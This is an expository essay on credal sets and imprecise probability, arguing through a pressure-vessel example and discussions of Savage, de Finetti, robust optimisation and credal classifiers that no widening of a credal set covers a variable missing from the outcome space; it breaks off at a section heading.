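# Credal sets and missing variables: the limit set by a fixed outcome space

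## What does a credal set say, and about what?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a person uses in place of a single distribution when the evidence does not single one out. It is one of a family of methods called imprecise probability, which are used in statistics, engineering, economics, philosophy and computer science. For example, an engineer who knows only that a fault occurs somewhere between one day in ten and three days in ten can keep every probability in that range and work out the best and worst results that follow.

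Every distribution in a credal set assigns probabilities to the same list of possible outcomes. Seamus Bradley (2019) makes this part of the basic idea in *Imprecise Probabilities*, where the members of the set are all "defined over the same state space". So a credal set can represent doubt about how probable a listed outcome is. Whether it can also represent doubt about the list itself is a separate question, which matters in practice because an unlisted outcome can do as much harm as a listed one.

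### The definitions, with a pressure vessel

An engineer describes tomorrow's state of a pressure vessel in a chemical plant with one variable (a feature whose value is uncertain). The variable is pressure, and its possible values are normal and high. The outcome space, written Ω, is the set of mutually exclusive outcomes on which she defines probabilities, in this case {normal, high}. If she used two variables with two values each, Ω would contain four combinations. An event is any set of outcomes in Ω, including Ω itself and the empty set. A distribution assigns each outcome a nonnegative number, and these numbers sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the numbers assigned to its outcomes.

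The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Ω as representing the ways the world could be, while Walley's *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) describes it as "the set of possibilities under consideration". These descriptions agree only if every way the world could be is under consideration.

Suppose the engineer's records support any probability of high pressure between 0.1 and 0.3. Her credal set C then contains every distribution p on Ω with 0.1 ≤ p(high) ≤ 0.3. *Introduction to imprecise probabilities* (Quaeghebeur, 2024), a set of lecture slides, requires only that a credal set be a non-empty set of distributions on Ω. The usual working definition also requires the set to be closed (it includes its boundary, here 0.1 and 0.3) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members, so if it has members with p(high)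 = 0.1 and p(high) = 0.3, it also has one with p(high) = 0.2).

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For high pressure these are 0.1 and 0.3, and for normal pressure they are 0.7 and 0.9. Either pair determines the other, because the upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite.

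Now let the loss be 0 if the pressure is normal and 10 if it is high. Under a single distribution p the expected loss is 0 × p(normal) + 10 × p(high). The lower and upper expected loss are the smallest and largest values that this sum takes as p runs through C:

- lower expected loss = 10 × 0.1 = 1
- upper expected loss = 10 × 0.3 = 3

An expected value changes linearly with the probabilities, so its minimum and maximum lie at the extreme points of the set, the members that are not averages of other members. Only these need checking, and the vessel's set has two. Bradley describes an interpretation of such bounds in terms of bets, which also applies to insurance. Someone who holds this credal set would pay up to 1 for full cover against the loss and would charge at least 3 to provide it. At prices in between, the set does not commit her to buying or selling cover.

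With only two outcomes, the interval for high pressure is equivalent to the credal set. With three, the intervals can contain less information than the set, as Walley shows with a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. Someone judges that a win is no more probable than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that fit these judgements form a triangle, which gives these probability intervals: 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. But the intervals alone also allow distributions in which a draw is more probable than a win. As a result, a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower expectation of 0 under the original judgements but −1/6 under the intervals.

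The largest credal set, called the vacuous credal set, contains every distribution on Ω. For the vessel, it allows any probability of high pressure from 0 to 1 and any expected loss from 0 to 10. Quaeghebeur's slides equate it with complete ignorance. They also define a vacuous set relative to an event S, which expresses that the outcome lies in S "and nothing more". When S is Ω, this means that even the vacuous credal set expresses that the outcome lies in Ω.

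Starting from that much ignorance also makes it hard to learn from evidence. The standard method is to update each member of the set separately by conditional probability. Members that give a hypothesis probability 0 or 1 keep that value whatever the evidence, and the members in between still fill the gap, so an interval from 0 to 1 typically stays an interval from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Walley was untroubled by this and thought vacuous models too trivial to be of much use in practice. Most applications start from a narrower set.

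A common method, called ε-contamination, starts from a best guess p and takes all mixtures (1 − ε)p + εq, where q may be any distribution on Ω. If the engineer's best guess for high pressure is 0.125 and she sets ε at 0.2, the mixtures give high pressure a probability from 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is the vessel's credal set again. Since q is a distribution on Ω, it also assigns all its probability to normal and high.

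### Why people gave up the single distribution

The simplest reason to use a credal set is that evidence is scarce. Quaeghebeur compares a coin tossed twice with one tossed two million times, each landing heads half the time. The standard estimate of the probability of heads is 1/2 for both coins, so it doesn't distinguish them. A credal set can, with a wide interval for the first coin and a very narrow one for the second.

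Evidence can also be plentiful but too coarse. In another of Quaeghebeur's examples, the list of possible blood groups (A, B, AB and O) is not in doubt, but a cheap blood test cannot distinguish A from B. Of eight people tested, five are A or B, one is AB and two are O. The share of group A could then be anything from 0 to 5/8, with group B making up the rest of the 5/8. If a treatment works with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 in groups A, B, AB and O respectively, its expected effectiveness is between 0.425 and 0.4875, and the data cannot narrow this range.

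Conflicting evidence is a third reason to use credal sets. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, a compromise probability of exactly one half misrepresents both reports. The width of an interval is therefore an unreliable measure of how much evidence it is based on, since a wide interval may reflect either disagreement between good sources or a lack of sources.

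Whether probability is spread evenly over a quantity's range depends on how the quantity is described. This is a problem for a defender of single distributions who recommends an even spread when nothing is known about the quantity. In Bradley's example from climate models, the rate at which ice falls through a cloud is inversely related to the time it stays there, so an even spread over one is an uneven spread over the other. A modeller who spreads probability evenly over either one claims knowledge she does not have, and what she claims to know depends only on which description she chose.

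The best-known case is an urn that holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Daniel Ellsberg used it in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) to argue against the view that rational choices always reveal definite probabilities. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. A credal set that fixes red at 1/3 and lets black range from 0 to 2/3 allows both. The urn is still hard to better as an illustration of what a credal set represents, though the Stanford Encyclopedia cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than its fame suggests, and a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging it.

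Isaac Levi and Peter Walley did most to turn these motives into a theory. Levi, a philosopher, argued from the 1970s on that a rational person's state of belief may be a convex set of distributions. He wanted the set to include weighted averages of its members because he saw them as possible compromises between conflicting distributions. Walley, a statistician, developed the mathematics in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, it was the most complete account of the subject for more than two decades.

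Levi insisted on distinguishing two views of a credal set. On the first, the set lists guesses about a single correct distribution that the person has but cannot identify exactly. On the second, no single distribution is correct for her, and every member of the set is a permissible basis for her decisions. *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (Levi 1985) defends the second view, arguing that on some evidence a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary", however clearly the person knows her own mind. The two views lead to different accounts of rational choice, but on both, every member of the set has the same outcome space.

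### Three things the engineer may not know

The engineer does not know how probable high pressure is. High pressure is a listed outcome, so her credal set represents this ignorance directly. She also knows that more readings from the gauge would reduce it by narrowing the interval.

Now suppose the vessel ruptures. The pressure is then neither normal nor high, because no closed vessel remains to hold it. Rupture is a missing outcome, a possible value of the variable that the list leaves out. Each distribution in C divides a total probability of 1 between normal and high, so rupture gets none, and the loss table has no entry for it. If a rupture had a loss of 1,000 and a probability of 0.01, it would contribute 10 to the expected loss, but the interval from 1 to 3 does not include that contribution. The engineer could add a residual outcome, "anything else", but she would then have to assign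 a probability and a loss to something she cannot describe.

Corrosion is a different sort of omission. Suppose nobody at the plant has thought about the state of the vessel's wall. The list of pressures may still be complete, since the pressure is normal or high whether the wall is sound or corroded. The wall's condition is a missing variable. Adding it splits each outcome in two, so that "normal" becomes "normal with a sound wall" and "normal with a corroded wall". Walley does the same on a small scale when he divides the draw in his football match into draws with goals and draws without. The split matters for the vessel because the losses may depend on the wall's condition. Whoever assigned a loss of 0 to normal pressure was implicitly assuming a sound wall, but a corroded one may leak at normal pressure.

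A missing variable can be harder to notice than a missing outcome. When the vessel ruptures, the gauge gives a reading that fits nothing on the list, but a missing variable can stay hidden through years of readings correctly recorded as "normal" or "high". Its effects may then be mistaken for chance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example in which two classes of data points overlap when a learning program has only one feature, so some errors look like irreducible randomness. With a second feature, the classes separate cleanly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding a feature replaces the space in which the problem was set, whereas the usual claim that more data reduces uncertainty assumes that the space stays fixed.

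Both omissions are easier to handle once someone names them. An engineer who suspects corrosion but has no idea how probable it is can add it to the list and hold a wide credal set on the larger space. Her ignorance then concerns the probability of a listed outcome. The hard case is a possibility that nobody has named. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect different fields' labels for it, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics and the "small worlds problem" in decision theory. Philosophers also use the term "state space uncertainty", which Richard Bradley and Drechsler (2014), in *Types of uncertainty*, define as being unsure how to construct an exhaustive list of states. They treat it as different in kind from the uncertainty ordinarily measured by probabilities on those states. The engineer can be in this condition if she knows that earlier lists at her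 plant proved incomplete but has no candidate for what is missing from this one.

Levi saw part of the difficulty. In his theory, a person's credal set rests on her body of knowledge, the things she takes as certain, and that knowledge must entail that exactly one item on the list is true. She therefore fully believes that the list is complete before she assigns any probabilities. Levi granted that no inquirer ever reaches a finest list, one that no further distinction could split, and he assumed that people who widen their horizons can consistently carry over the judgements they have already made. That assumption suits corrosion, which splits outcomes already on the list, but it fits rupture less well, because rupture contradicts what the engineer took as certain.

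Levi, Walley and the others built credal sets for the first kind of ignorance, which Ellsberg's urn illustrates well. The bettor does not know how many balls are black, but she knows that every ball is red, black or yellow. It is much less clear how much credal sets can help someone who might draw a green ball, or who has never thought to ask what the balls are made of.

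## Why does a wider credal set not cover a missing variable?

Widening a credal set adds distributions to it, but only distributions on the same outcome space. The engineer with the pressure vessel can widen her range for the probability of high pressure from 0.1–0.3 to 0.05–0.5, and then to 0–1. This last range gives the vacuous credal set, which already contains every distribution on her outcome space, and it raises her upper expected loss from 3 to 10. But suppose the vessel's wall may be corroded, which she has never considered, and that this makes the expected loss 15. Her upper bound of 10 is then too low, even though it comes from the widest set available to her.

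### Why no set on Ω is wide enough

Bradley's definition of a probability function requires p(Ω) = 1. Every member of a credal set meets this condition, so the lower and upper probabilities of Ω are both 1, whether the set contains a single distribution or every distribution on Ω (the vacuous set). Someone who holds the vacuous set is therefore just as sure that Ω includes every possible outcome as someone who holds a single distribution.

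Even if the engineer adds a missing outcome such as rupture to her list, her old distributions, carried over unchanged, all assign it probability 0.

Requiring a credal set to be convex does not add a missing variable, and neither does dropping that requirement. If p and q are distributions on Ω, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q gives Ω a probability of λ + (1 − λ) = 1, so it is also a distribution on Ω. Without the convexity requirement, the set can have gaps, but its members are still distributions on Ω.

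More expressive tools than credal sets have the same limit. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* explains a theory in which a person expresses her uncertainty through the gambles she would accept. A gamble attaches a gain or loss to each possible outcome, and one axiom requires her to accept every gamble that never results in a loss. Suppose a contract pays the engineer 1 at normal or high pressure but costs her 1,000 if the vessel ruptures. On the space {normal, high}, this contract is a sure gain of 1, so the axiom requires her to accept it, even in the vacuous model, the least committal one the theory allows.

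In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, Svetlova and van Elst (2014) find the same pattern in economic theory. To represent deep uncertainty, many economists replaced the single distribution with a set of distributions, non-additive probabilities, or degrees of possibility. Most of them still assumed that the list of states was exhaustive. Svetlova and van Elst conclude that representing unawareness requires a different sort of model, in which the decision maker's own list is incomplete.

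Corrosion is different because the engineer may be right to give Ω a probability of 1. Her mistake is to treat each pressure as a single outcome with a single loss. The expected loss is then a weighted average of 0 and 10, so it cannot exceed 10 no matter how she divides the probability between the two pressures.

Until the engineer thinks of the wall, she has no credal set for its condition, not even a vacuous one. Faulkner and colleagues use roulette to make the relevant distinction. A gambler who knows only European wheels does not imagine that the ball could land on 00, as it can on an American wheel, but she still has a list of possible numbers for the next spin. Someone who is unaware that she lacks knowledge of a thing has an empty list of possible values for it. No probability distribution exists on an empty list, because there are no values whose probabilities could sum to 1.

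### What follows once corrosion has a name

Suppose an inspector mentions corrosion. The engineer now has a second variable, Z, for the condition of the wall, which is either sound or corroded. Her new outcome space contains four combinations of pressure and wall condition. She has evidence about the pressure but none about the wall.

She can carry over what she knows without adding anything by using the natural extension, the widest credal set on the larger space that agrees with her old set C. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, describe it as the "least committal" coherent extension. Here it contains every joint distribution whose marginal on pressure belongs to C. She gets the marginal by summing over the states of the wall, so the probability of high pressure is the probability of "high and sound" plus that of "high and corroded".

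She can construct any member of the extension by picking a distribution p from C and then dividing p(normal) and p(high) between sound and corroded in any proportions. She can put all the probability on corroded or all of it on sound, so the probability of corrosion ranges from 0 to 1. The same holds for any event that concerns Z alone and is neither impossible nor certain.

The losses now depend on both variables:

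| | Sound wall | Corroded wall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure | 0 | 10 |
| High pressure | 10 | 100 |

For a given p, the largest expected loss comes from putting all the probability of each pressure on whichever state of the wall is worse at that pressure. Writing L(ω, z) for the loss at pressure ω and wall condition z, this gives

upper expected loss = the largest value, over all p in C, of the sum over ω of p(ω) × max over z of L(ω, z).

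A corroded wall is worse at both pressures, so the upper expected loss uses its losses, 10 at low pressure and 100 at high pressure. It is largest when p(high) = 0.3, where it equals 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37. The lower expected loss is still 1, with a sound wall and p(high) = 0.1. The range has grown from 1–3 to 1–37, and the engineer should now charge at least 37 for insurance she would have sold for 3.

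Widening the set as far as possible raised the bound only to 10. Adding the missing variable raised it to 37, even though she kept her range for the probability of high pressure at 0.1 to 0.3. The expected loss of 15 at the start of this example lies between these bounds. It arises if high pressure has a probability of 0.2, which her original credal set allows, and the wall is equally likely to be sound or corroded at either pressure. The expected loss is then 2 with a sound wall and 28 with a corroded one, which average to 15.

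The engineer calculated the old bound correctly, but she assumed that the loss depends on pressure alone. That assumption was in the loss table, so no change to the credal set could remove it.

The figure of 37 also depends on the inspector's remark, because the engineer cannot take a maximum over z until she has a list of its values and a loss for each. It accounts only for corrosion. If the relief valve may also be jammed, and this raises the loss at high pressure with a corroded wall from 100 to 400, the upper expected loss becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 400 = 127. Adding another variable cannot lower the upper bound as long as the old loss for each outcome is among the new ones.

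Evidence about the wall can lower the upper expected loss. Suppose inspections show that the probability of corrosion is at most 0.1. If corrosion is independent of pressure, the upper expected loss is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 37 = 6.4. Without that assumption, corrosion might occur only when pressure is high, and the upper expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. We cannot choose between these figures using separate records of pressure and corrosion, because such records don't show how often the two occur together. *Uncertainty from the Small to the Large* (2021) describes a similar gap in the study of choice. An observer sees a person's decisions in two separate problems but never sees her bet on both at once. The observer can work out her beliefs about each problem, but whether her joint beliefs are unique is "more subtle".

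### When an omission does no harm

Most of the variables a model leaves out don't matter. The engineer's list omits the colour of the vessel's paint, for example, without weakening her bound. Her original bound of 3 holds if the loss depends only on the pressure and the true distribution of pressure, under the action she takes, lies in her credal set C. Whatever other variables exist, the expected loss is then the sum of p(ω)L(ω) for some p in C, and it can't exceed 3 because 3 is the maximum of that sum over C.

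A loss table can also satisfy a weaker requirement, that its figures be correct on average. Suppose the engineer took the figure of 10 from the plant's accounts, as the average cost of a day with high pressure. If the wall was corroded on some of those days, the average already includes the cost of corrosion, even though nobody at the plant has heard of corrosion. The figure stays correct as long as the share of high-pressure days with a corroded wall does not change. That share is likely to grow as the vessel ages, and the figure will then be too low.

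Even when the loss depends only on pressure, a hidden variable can also make the engineer's bound fail by changing the probability of high pressure. Suppose pressure is high on 10% of cool days and 40% of hot days, and a third of the days in her records were hot. Pressure was then high on 20% of the recorded days, which is well inside her range. During a heatwave every day is hot, so the probability of high pressure is 0.4 and the expected loss is 4, above her bound of 3. If she never recorded the weather, she has no warning of this.

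A change of policy can do the same without any change in the weather. Suppose the operators have run a cooling pump on hot days and left it off on cool ones. The records for days without the pump show high pressure only 10% of the time, so a manager who wants to save electricity concludes that the pump is unnecessary and switches it off for good. If the pressure is high on every hot day without the pump, the overall probability is now 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.4. The 10% figure was accurate, but only for the cool days on which the operators had chosen to leave the pump off.

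Decision theorists usually exclude this possibility by assumption. Svetlova and van Elst note that in the usual framework the outside world determines which state occurs, and Vicig and Seidenfeld, in their analysis of Ellsberg's urn, assume that the bettor's choices do not affect what the urn contains. That assumption is reasonable for an urn, but for the vessel the engineer needs a separate credal set for each action she might take, and records made under one policy may be poor evidence about another.

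In both the heatwave and the pump example, a wider credal set would have been enough, because a range that reached 0.4 would have included the true probability. Imprecision can stand in for a hidden variable in this way when the variable affects the probabilities of listed outcomes, but it cannot cover an effect on the losses from those outcomes.

### Savage's grand world

If the outcome space is too small, an obvious reply is to start with one detailed enough to include every variable. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic account of decision-making with subjective probabilities, the American statistician Leonard Savage called such a complete description a grand world and a simplified one a small world.

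Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, retell one of Savage's examples. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and he must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The only states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. This small world leaves out, for example, whether the stove works and whether anyone at the table is allergic to eggs. A state of the grand world would specify these facts and every other one that could matter.

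In a grand world, corrosion and rupture are on the list from the start, and a probability of 1 for Ω does no harm. But the engineer would still need a credal set on this space. If she takes the vacuous one, every event that is neither impossible nor certain can have any probability from 0 to 1. The expected loss of any action then ranges from its smallest conceivable loss to its largest. Shutting the vessel down causes the worse accident in some conceivable states, and keeping it running does in others, so the set does not rank the two actions by expected loss. French (2015), in *Cynefin*, describes the same problem for analysts whose plausible probabilities effectively range from 0 to 1, and observes that an analysis then resolves few issues.

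Using her evidence about pressure would help her little, as the natural extension shows. Let z now stand for everything about the world other than the pressure, and suppose that at either pressure some combination of circumstances, however strange, leads to the same worst loss M. The maximum loss over z is then M at both normal and high pressure, so the upper expected loss is M whatever probability of high pressure she infers from years of readings.

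If she knew a limit on the loss, she could bound the expected loss without listing the causes. An insurer whose contract caps the payout at 50 knows that its expected payout is at most 50, whatever goes wrong with the vessel. But this bound comes from the contract and would be the same with any credal set or none.

Savage did not expect anyone to work in a grand world. His son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes his remark that planning even a picnic in this way is "utterly beyond our power". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Binmore explains that Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with each other. To make them consistent, she starts with snap judgements, considers what she would believe after each piece of information she might receive,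 and revises the judgements that clash. Savage did this himself after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of his own choices were inconsistent. A person can finish this process only in a small world. Binmore argues that in science nobody can even guess which state spaces will seem reasonable in future. Nobody would blame Newton, for example, for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add.

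Engineers work in both small and large worlds. In an example from *Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds*, a manufacturer minimizing the tin in a 12-ounce soup can is in a small world, where geometry gives the best design. An aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system is in a large world, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

Small worlds are therefore unavoidable, so it is important to remember that people choose them. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct small worlds as frameworks for their judgements. On his account, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. It is good for the vessel's gauge, which has a known range of readings, but poor for all the ways a vessel can fail. French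 similarly complains that, in published research, too many authors and editors take a 95% interval to cover all the potential for error, when the model behind it may omit a relevant part of reality.

### De Finetti's open list of events

The opposite reply is to start without a fixed outcome space. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built his theory of probability on random quantities, by which he meant definite numbers that a person does not know. That person states probabilities for whichever events she has considered, without having to list all possible outcomes. When a new event comes up, she works out what her earlier probabilities imply about it.

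De Finetti's fundamental theorem makes this last step exact. If a person's probabilities for some events are coherent (no combination of bets at the corresponding odds would lose her money in every possible case), then the coherent values for any new event form a non-empty closed interval. She finds its ends by approximating the new event from below and above with events she has already assessed. For example, suppose the engineer gives high pressure a probability of 0.2 and then considers a leak. If she knows of no logical connection between leaks and pressure, the interval for a leak is 0 to 1. If she knows that the vessel can leak only at high pressure, a leak cannot be more probable than high pressure, so the interval is 0 to 0.2.

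She can assign probabilities to two new events one at a time. The probability of corrosion can be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability of "corroded and at high pressure" anything from 0 to 0.2. If she chooses 0.1 for corrosion, the second range shrinks to 0–0.1. Vicig and Seidenfeld note that the order of the steps does not restrict which pair of values she can reach. They also point out that if she keeps the lower end of each interval as a lower probability, instead of choosing values, she gets the natural extension. De Finetti's method therefore gives the same interval for corrosion as the credal set did, and she can calculate it only once she has thought of corrosion.

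De Finetti saw such an interval as a sign of unfinished work. In an example from a paper he wrote with Savage, someone who knows only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle can put bounds on its area, but the triangle still has one definite area. Similarly, he thought, a range for the probability of an event shows only that the starting data do not determine that probability. He would have told the engineer to think harder about corrosion until she had a number. That is sound advice if she already has corrosion in mind, but it doesn't help her notice a possibility she hasn't considered.

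De Finetti's formulation also gives less freedom from a fixed space than it appears to. Wheeler remarks that it is mathematically equivalent to the formulation with a fixed space, given a suitable translation that combines the possible values of all the quantities involved. The person still has to decide which values are possible, because coherence depends on what her bets would pay in every possible case. If the engineer has assessed "normal or high" as certain, the theorem gives rupture an interval from 0 to 0. To give it any other probability, she has to withdraw an earlier judgement. She could have left room for rupture by giving normal pressure 0.8 and high pressure 0.15, but the remaining 0.05 would then in effect be the probability of a residual outcome.

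De Finetti's approach realistically describes how people extend their opinions, one question at a time, without claiming to have foreseen every question. But it doesn't protect them before a new question comes up. If the engineer sells insurance on the vessel for 3 on Monday and hears about corrosion on Tuesday, she can then work out that she should have charged 37, but she is still bound by Monday's contract.

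## Do robust optimisation and robust learning avoid the problem?

People use robust methods to get acceptable results even when their model is somewhat wrong. An incomplete outcome space is one way for a model to be wrong, so these methods are natural candidates for dealing with it. Their uses range from planning power stations to training image classifiers, and the methods differ in which errors they allow for.

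### Robust optimisation around an estimate

In distributionally robust optimisation, a decision maker estimates a distribution from data and then protects herself against every distribution in a set around it, called the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the problem as choosing the action x with the smallest value of

the largest expected loss E[ℓ(x, Z)] under any distribution in the ambiguity set,

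where Z is the uncertain quantity and ℓ(x, Z) is the loss. The ambiguity set therefore does the work of a credal set, and she picks the action with the lowest upper expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who asked how many newspapers a seller should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

Many ambiguity sets are balls, which contain every distribution within some radius of the estimated distribution. Their contents depend on how the decision maker measures the difference between two distributions. Suppose a quantity can be 0, 1 or 10, and the data contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s but no 10s. The estimated probabilities are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

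One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a candidate distribution p to the estimate p̂, the sum of p(v) × ln(p(v)/p̂(v)) over the values v. If p gives 10 any positive probability, the divergence is infinite because p̂(10) = 0. Every distribution in a ball of finite radius therefore gives 10 probability 0. If the loss equals the value, the upper expected loss reaches 1 at a radius of ln 2, about 0.69, and stays there at any larger finite radius.

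The Wasserstein-1 distance gives a different result. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Moving probability 0.1 from 1 to 10 takes 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A ball of radius 0.9 therefore contains the distribution with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on 0, 1 and 10, which raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 1.4. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) gives the general result that, if all distances are finite, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any value.

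Some divergences allow new values, so the difference is not simply between divergences and distances. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric, and when taken from the estimate to the candidate, it stays finite even if the candidate adds a new value. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, also allows new values.

| Measure | Smallest radius at which 10 can have probability 0.1 |
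|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, candidate to estimate | none |
| Kullback–Leibler, estimate to candidate | 0.105 |
| Total variation | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.9 |

Total variation and the reversed divergence do not depend on how far away the new value is, so the answer depends on where the decision maker ends her list. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the expected value can be just over 100 if the list ends at 1,000, and just over 100,000 if it ends at a million. A Wasserstein-1 ball of radius 0.9 limits the rise in expected value to 0.9, however long the list. The same limit applies to the expected loss only if the loss grows no faster than the distance. If the value 10 stands for a rupture that causes a loss of 1,000, the same ball allows an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.4, and the decision maker has to know the loss from a rupture although she has never seen one.

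Optimising against a ball that includes rare or unseen values also tends to lead to expensive precautions. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, illustrate this with a small power system. Demand net of renewable generation is normally 1, 1.5 or 2, but it rises to 4 in an extreme event, such as a long wind drought, with an estimated probability of 1%. The worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15 raises that probability to 8.5%. The planner then adds 1.5 units of capacity, the maximum allowed, instead of the 0.5 units it would add using the estimate alone.

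Shen and colleagues consider this too cautious. They add a Kullback–Leibler term to the distance, which lowers the worst-case probability to 4.79%. But they prove that every distribution in the new set gives positive probability only to scenarios already in the estimate. A wind drought worse than all of these now has probability 0 at any radius, so the planners must make sure their scenarios are severe enough.

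### A coordinate without a distance

So far the new value has been a missing outcome on a known scale. Control engineers sometimes use a broader term for this case. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) uses "unmodeled disturbances" for cases in which the estimated range of a disturbance differs from its true range. A gust stronger than any the designer allowed for would be an example. Wind is already a variable in the equations, so a distance-based ambiguity set can include stronger gusts.

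A missing variable has no such place, because Kuhn and colleagues define the cost of moving probability only between possible values of Z. If Z is the pressure in the engineer's vessel, she has a defined cost for moving probability from normal to high pressure, but not from a sound wall to a corroded one, because the wall's condition is not part of any value of Z. A larger radius only lets her move more probability between the two pressures.

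Once someone has named corrosion, she can extend the cost to pairs of pressure and wall condition, but she has to choose how. If she counts only differences in pressure, moving probability from sound to corroded has zero cost, and the new ball is the natural extension of the old one. Kuhn and colleagues' definition permits this choice. If she instead gives the move a high cost, the probability of corrosion stays close to her initial estimate. She can't tell from her pressure records which cost is right.

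### Decision processes with uncertain transitions

Many decisions come in sequence, and each one changes the situation for the next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a list of states, a list of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) surveys versions that replace these probabilities with sets of distributions. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. This is useful when, for example, she knows only that a car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms and so cannot predict exactly how it will accelerate.

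The sets contain distributions over a fixed list of states, and the calculations rely on that list being complete. In one of Badings and colleagues' examples, an action leads to a state s₁ with probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and the only other transition has probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two probabilities must sum to 1 and the second is at most 0.4, so the probability of reaching s₁ is at least 0.6. If the action can also lead to an unlisted state with probability 0.1, the probability of reaching s₁ can be 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, and the bound of 0.6 is wrong even though s₁ was on the list.

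A related model uses several complete decision processes and assumes that one of them is correct. The processes can differ in which transitions are possible, so a robot's planner can allow for a door that is locked in one and open in another. But they all share the same states, so the planner can't use them to allow for a room missing from the floor plan.

### Credal classifiers

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed number of labels. A credal classifier produces a credal set over the labels, which can represent how little information the training data provide about the input. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin build one in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) by training several neural networks from different random starting points. For a new image, each network produces a distribution over the labels, and the credal set contains all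 weighted averages of these distributions.

The program then computes an upper limit on the entropy of the distributions in the set (entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability). If this limit is too close to the maximum possible entropy for that number of labels, the program gives no answer. Otherwise it returns the smallest group of labels whose lower probability is at least a chosen level, such as 0.95.

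Caprio and colleagues found that these groups were small for images like those used in training and larger for unfamiliar ones, for example when a model trained on handwritten digits was given Japanese characters or pictures of clothing. A larger group is a useful warning that an image is unusual, but the model still treats a picture of a shirt as one of the digits 0 to 9. The lower probability of all ten digits together is 1, although the shirt is none of them. The guarantee that the group contains the correct label with probability 0.95 therefore assumes that the correct label is among those the model can choose from.

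Each network computes a count for every digit, which is large if many training examples of that digit resemble the new image. It then adds 1 to every count and divides by the total to get probabilities. If nothing in the training data resembles the shirt, all the counts are close to 0 and every digit gets a probability of about 1/10, so the network treats an image that matches no digit as equally likely to be any of them.

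If all the networks gave 1/10 to every digit, the credal set would shrink to a single distribution, and the program would classify its uncertainty as chance rather than lack of knowledge. In the experiments, the networks' predictions tended to differ more on unfamiliar images, so many of them could be detected. Given one clothing picture and one digit, the digit model's uncertainty was higher for the clothing 97% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Detection was less reliable on harder tasks, and a model trained on 100 classes of everyday images scored 73% against images from other sources.

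Researchers commonly use this kind of test to grade credal classifiers because, as *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains, there is no correct answer for how uncertain a model should be. But the test may reward the wrong thing. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports an objection by Li and colleagues, who argue that the uncertainty of such models (they discuss Bayesian models and ensembles) is about which label is correct, and that whether an input comes from another distribution is a different question. The classifier in *Credal Machine Learning* has credal sets that widen when an image's numerical features disagree with those of the training images, so it detects unfamiliar inputs by comparing features, and the width of the credal set reflects the result of that comparison.

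### The case for "epistemic AI"

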